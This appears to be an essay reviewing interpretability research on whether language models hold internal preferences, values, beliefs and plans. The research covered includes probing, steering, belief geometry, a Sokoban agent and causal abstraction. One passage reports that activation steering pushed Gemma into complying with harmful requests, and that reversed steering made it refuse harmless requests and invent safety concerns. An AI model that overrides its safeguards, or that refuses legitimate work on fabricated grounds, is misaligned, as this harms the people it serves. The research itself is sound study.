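Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran all three tests on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two models whose weights anyone can download and inspect. They showed the models two tasks at a time and let them choose which to carry out. The pool held 6,000 tasks, from mathematics problems to harmful requests. After fitting a utility to each task from these choices, they trained a probe to estimate it from the model's activity as it finished reading the task:

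estimated utility = w · x + b

Here x is a long list of numbers describing the activity, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the estimate rises as the activity moves in that direction.

On tasks the probe had not seen, its estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers kept a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. A probe could do fairly well just by recognising what a task is about, so they trained another on a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. This second probe predicted the choices less well than the one trained on the models' own activity.

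To shift Gemma's preferences, the researchers told it to play an "evil" character. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a reply that fulfilled each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

| Source of the score | Default assistant | "Evil" character |
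|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The researchers had trained the probe only on the default assistant, yet its ranking reversed when the character's preferences did. The encoder received the same conversations, including the instruction to be evil, but its ranking did not reverse. This evidence is impressive but narrow, because the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen.

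A finer version of the test worked in both models. The researchers gave each model a ten-sentence biography of a character, changing one sentence so that the character found a subject either fascinating or dull. Out of 50 tasks, the probe singled out the one on that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

For the third test, they added the direction to Gemma's activity at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. As the change went from −6% to +6% of the activity's usual size, the chance that Gemma chose the favoured task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. None of the methods they tried on Qwen, a larger model, produced a comparable swing, so the direction passes all three tests in Gemma but only two in Qwen.

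### What else the direction could be

A model told to be evil might simply register which task fits its instructions, and steering might work by strengthening that signal. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) give independent reason to take this reading seriously in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They looked for directions that correspond to values such as security and tradition, both in answers a model gave unprompted and in answers it gave after an instruction to hold the value. The two sets overlapped, but the part that appeared only with instructions also made models more compliant in general, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

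Gilg and colleagues reply that steering could make the evil character choose the harmless task, whereas a signal for obeying the prompt should have pushed it towards the harmful one. This rules out a general tendency to obey, but not a signal attached to each task that marks it as the one the model is supposed to pick, because steering at the words of the harmless task would raise that signal there. Their other evidence is better. They trained the probe without any instructions about character, and it also followed the model's preferences when instructions conflicted over a task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese given to a model told to love mathematics and hate cheese. A probe trained on the standard version of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, also worked on versions given their characters by further training rather than by a prompt.

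The direction may be too broad to be a utility. When the researchers steered Gemma along it at every word, at 5% of the usual size, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. The probe also scores true statements above false ones, although the model was not asked to choose between them. These results would fit a signal for something like approval, given the role the model is playing, that influences its choice of tasks among other things.

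An expected-utility model also weights utilities by probability. Suppose an AI model can choose between a guaranteed task A and a lottery with a 50% chance of task B. If the direction carries utility, raising B's score should raise the lottery's value half as much as it would raise the value of a guaranteed B. The experiment offered only guaranteed options, so its results support an internal ranking but not an internal calculation of expected utility.

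### A "value" that tracks confidence

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for value in the reinforcement learning sense, which is the reward an agent can expect from a given situation onward. Unlike value, the utility of an outcome does not depend on how likely the agent is to reach it.

They built the axis from 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. Once that model has worked out the criterion, every paragraph it writes meets it. The axis is the difference between Qwen3-8B's average activity just after the words that meet the criterion and just before them. It separated the moments before and after those words well on 25 new criteria.

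Steering along the axis changed behaviour in unrelated tasks. On competition mathematics problems, raising the value made Qwen3-8B less likely to correct itself and more likely to predict that its answer would be right. On programming problems, it wrote shorter solutions with fewer explanatory comments. Lowering the value had the opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of the model to pick one particular word from lists of four or five. The versions picked the trained word 88% of the time, up from 27%. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, the axis ranked it above the alternatives in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When it appeared in the user's list, the ranking hardly changed. When the researchers raised the value at one option in the user's text, the original model did not choose that option more often.

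The axis therefore fails the third test as a measure of how much the model wants an option, but passes as a measure of its confidence that its current attempt is going well. A second axis, built by comparing the paragraph after the model's first success with the paragraph before it, raised the rate at which the model chose the steered option from about 38% to 44%, so the first axis didn't fail because Qwen3-8B ignores changes to the user's text. A formal agent model includes both wanting and confidence, but the first axis is closer to a probability of success than to a utility. A direction can respond to trained preferences and change behaviour when steered, yet still play a different part from the one its name suggests.

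### Preferences with no trace in the text

Steering usually changes what a model writes, and the model then reads its own words. If it writes a gloomy description of a place and later avoids that place, the description alone may have caused the avoidance. Berg and Kaiser (2026) worked around this problem in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They had a model write, without steering, about its visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then ran the finished text through the model again and steered it only during the passages about one zone, along a direction derived from descriptions of good and bad states of mind. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

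The words were identical in every condition, but the cache differed. The cache stores the results of processing earlier text, which the model uses to produce each new word. In five of seven models, the more positive the steering had been for a zone, the more the model favoured it. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect. Steering along directions for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor, or fast and slow, had a smaller effect.

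This may not be a preference about the model's own state. When the same passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them moved the model's choice just as much. The steering also moved the model's predictions about what Sam, who had been to neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the good or bad quality attaches mainly to the zone. This is quite close to how a utility function works, since it assigns numbers to options and doesn't represent feelings.

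They also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, one tool to apply the steering to itself and another to remove it. The model removed strongly negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4–5% for positive steering. But it didn't seek positive steering significantly more often than when it had experienced none. If a positive state were just an outcome with high utility, we would expect the model to seek it as well as to escape the negative one. An assistant that has learned to keep its output in good order might reset itself after noticing that its writing had turned bleak, but would have no reason to do so when the writing was cheerful.

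The researchers repeated the choice experiment at successive stages of OLMo's training. The direction was already present before the model learned to be an assistant, but it had almost no effect on choice then. That effect grew mainly at the stage where developers show the model pairs of answers and make the better one more likely. Training seems to have connected an existing representation to choice, which is a causal explanation of how the model came to have this pattern of behaviour.

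Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, even though Gilg and colleagues' steering worked well in it. Evidently, we can't assume that a quantity found in one network plays the same role in another.

### Beliefs with a predictable shape

The evidence for internal beliefs is in some ways stronger than the evidence for utilities, because probability theory specifies exactly how beliefs should change. Adam Shai and colleagues used this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), where they trained small transformers to predict symbols from a source that moves between hidden states.

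Suppose the source has three states, A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. After each letter, the source stays where it is with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. An ideal observer who starts with no idea of the state gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is "a", Bayes' rule raises A to 80%. Allowing for a possible move then gives

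0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.73

so the observer expects to find the source in A with probability 73% and in B or C with probability 13.5% each.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about A, B or C at the corners. Each new symbol moves the point. For some sources, the points reached by all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated such a fractal before training a network, then found a linear map from the network's activity to the triangle that reproduced it. With another source, the activity distinguished beliefs that imply the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Representing only the next prediction would not require this distinction.

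Few formal models of agents have made such a detailed and risky prediction about what is inside a system. But the networks were small, their task was to predict rather than choose, and the evidence came from reading their activity without changing it.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) asked how a transformer could do the updating. An ideal observer updates step by step, since each belief depends on the one before. A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier symbols, has to combine them all at once by adding up their contributions. The researchers modified the equations of ideal prediction to account for that limit. The modified equations predicted in detail how much attention the network pays to each earlier symbol and the distorted shape its beliefs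 take after the first layer. Later layers bring those beliefs closer to the ideal.

In the source above, for instance, what the observer learns about the current state is worth 0.85 times as much one step later, and about 0.2 times as much after ten steps. A network that adds up evidence should discount old letters accordingly. This is the kind of correction McMullin asked for, because it was motivated by how the network is built rather than by a wish to fit the data better. It also turns a claim about what the network computes into a claim about how the network computes it.

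### Plans inside a puzzle-solver

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues went on to change what they found inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent is a neural network that developers trained by rewarding it for solving levels. Nobody gave it a search procedure or a model of the game.

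The researchers trained probes to read, for each square of the warehouse, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed a route. The route developed over several rounds of internal processing, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. During training, such plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to think.

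They then edited the plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they changed the activity at the relevant squares so that the plan followed the long route, and the agent usually took it. "It went that way because it had planned to" is therefore a causal explanation of what this agent did, just as "it scores a queen above a rook" is for a chess engine, even though nobody programmed the agent's plan. Unlike Friedman's billiard player, who may have no equations in his head, this agent turned out to have something much like the planning that its behaviour suggested. The plans show how the agent intends to get the boxes to their targets, but not that it represents how much a solved level is worth. It may not need to, because it has only ever had one kind of goal.

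### World models that agents cannot do without

Perhaps experiments like these are unnecessary, because any sufficiently capable agent must have an internal model of its world. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). If an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals with a limited rate of failure, an observer can estimate the probabilities that govern its environment from the agent's choices alone. The estimates get better as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals longer.

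Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than k times. The chance of more than six openings is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A competent agent therefore steps right when k is 6 and left when k is 7, and from this switch the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, because they can do well without revealing such probabilities.

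The agent's policy encodes the 70% in the sense that someone can calculate it from the policy, but the agent may not use it. A table listing the right first step for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem, and the observer could recover the 70% from it, even though no entry stores that number and nothing uses it.

Nobody could build such a table for a rich environment, because the number of possible goals grows very quickly with their length. A real agent has to compute its answers from something more compact, most obviously a reusable model of the environment. This is a good argument, but it depends on limits of memory and training, which are not part of the theorem. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its model on any given occasion. A network could represent the probabilities for the door accurately and still act from habit when it reaches the door. Testing whether it uses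 the model requires an intervention like the one on the Sokoban agent.

### Testing a whole algorithm

An agent model usually describes how certain quantities fit together, as well as implying that they exist. For example, the assistant might estimate a risk and then compare it with a threshold set by how bad the possible outcomes would be. Causal abstraction is a formal test for such claims. It defines a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

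The school algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the units, carries a 1 if they reach ten, and then adds the tens and any carry. It carries a 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 but nothing in 18 + 11 = 29. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second would change the answer from 91 to 81. To test a network, a researcher runs it on both sums and copies the activity thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first. The network passes if it now answers 81, and if similar swaps between many other pairs of sums also produce the wrong answers the algorithm predicts. The usual score is the share of swaps that match the algorithm's predictions.

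A single unit rarely encodes a whole variable, such as the carry in addition. Researchers therefore search for an alignment map, which redescribes the units' activity so that one part of the new description behaves like the carry. They swap that part and translate the result back into unit activity.

Even a perfect score on this test cannot distinguish between some agent models. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, the assistant's estimate is 30% in the accurate-belief model and 63% in the inflated-belief model. If a researcher copies that estimate into the processing of a patient whose true risk is 10%, both models predict that the assistant will now flag him. Each estimate in one model corresponds to exactly one in the other, so no swap between patients can tell the models apart. The test can show that the assistant uses something that tracks risk, but to learn whether it is an estimate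 of 30% or 63%, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as how the assistant treats a coin with known odds.

### Mappings that make any network pass

The test also depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under mild assumptions that, with no restriction on the maps, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is. It also assumes that every layer preserves the information in the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

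The reason is that a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm itself. Since the network's activity still contains everything about the input, the map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and find a pattern of activity that makes the network produce that output. Dewey's utility function similarly fits every policy because it contains the policy.

The researchers showed that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences like "Ann and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The researchers tried to align a simple algorithm for this task with models of up to 410 million parameters. Using non-linear maps, they got perfect alignment scores on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They could also align the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task.

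Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that, under a liberal enough mapping, every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, because its swaps create combinations that no input would produce, but meeting it does not solve the problem.

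One reply is that the maps overfit. Sutter and colleagues grant that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that the best way to approach the question of what a system computes is through generalisation and prediction. That seems right, but the standard has to be demanding. Success on more examples of the same kind proves little, because the perfect scores on random networks came from sentences held back from training.

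Another reply is to allow only simple maps, and the experiments give it some support. With linear maps, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and simpler and simpler maps sufficed as training went on. How simple the map can be is therefore evidence about what the network has learned. But some networks appear to store some information in non-linear form, which a linear map would miss, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

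### Linear maps that mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem either. Suppose, for example, that a toy network has memorised every sum, and that its activity also includes two other numbers, c and a. The first, c, is 1 if adding the units digits produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't, but no later part of the network uses it. The network adds 10 × a to its answer, but a is always 0 in normal use. A researcher then describes the activity by c and a − c instead of by c and a, which is a linear change.

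For 27 + 64, c is 1 and a − c is −1. Swapping in c = 0 from 18 + 11 while holding a − c at −1 changes a from 0 to −1, and the answer drops from 91 to 81. The same swap works for every pair of sums, so the network passes the test for carrying the 1 even though it never carries the 1. It passes because the swap links c, which only distinguishes the inputs, to a, an unrelated direction that changes the output.

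Something like this seems to happen in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it adds two-digit numbers. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the model's activity that behaved like the carry under swaps. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Deleting the whole two-dimensional part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally rely on that part, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

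Researchers had already argued over a related case. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can work through activity that normally has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may overlap with such activity, so its involvement doesn't make a finding false. The newer work instead attributes the fault to linking two directions that the network keeps separate. This is a better diagnosis, but it requires a way to tell that the directions are separate, and the researchers admit that they cannot yet define separateness exactly.

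They also suspect that probes have the same weakness, since a direction that predicts one thing might happen to steer another. This is less likely for the preference direction in Gemma than for an alignment map. A search for a map selects whatever makes the swaps work, whereas Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only to predict utilities and then found that it steered choices. A probe trained only to predict need not steer anything. In the toy network, a probe for the carry would find c, but pushing c up or down would do nothing. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a direction chosen only for its predictions moved choices from 1% to 99%.

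Still, steering only shows what a direction can do when someone intervenes on it, not whether Gemma normally relies on it. A researcher could delete the direction and see whether Gemma's choices become less orderly. If they did, that would be good evidence that the model normally relies on it. If they did not, the result would be hard to interpret, because Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all track preferences, and any of the others might take its place.
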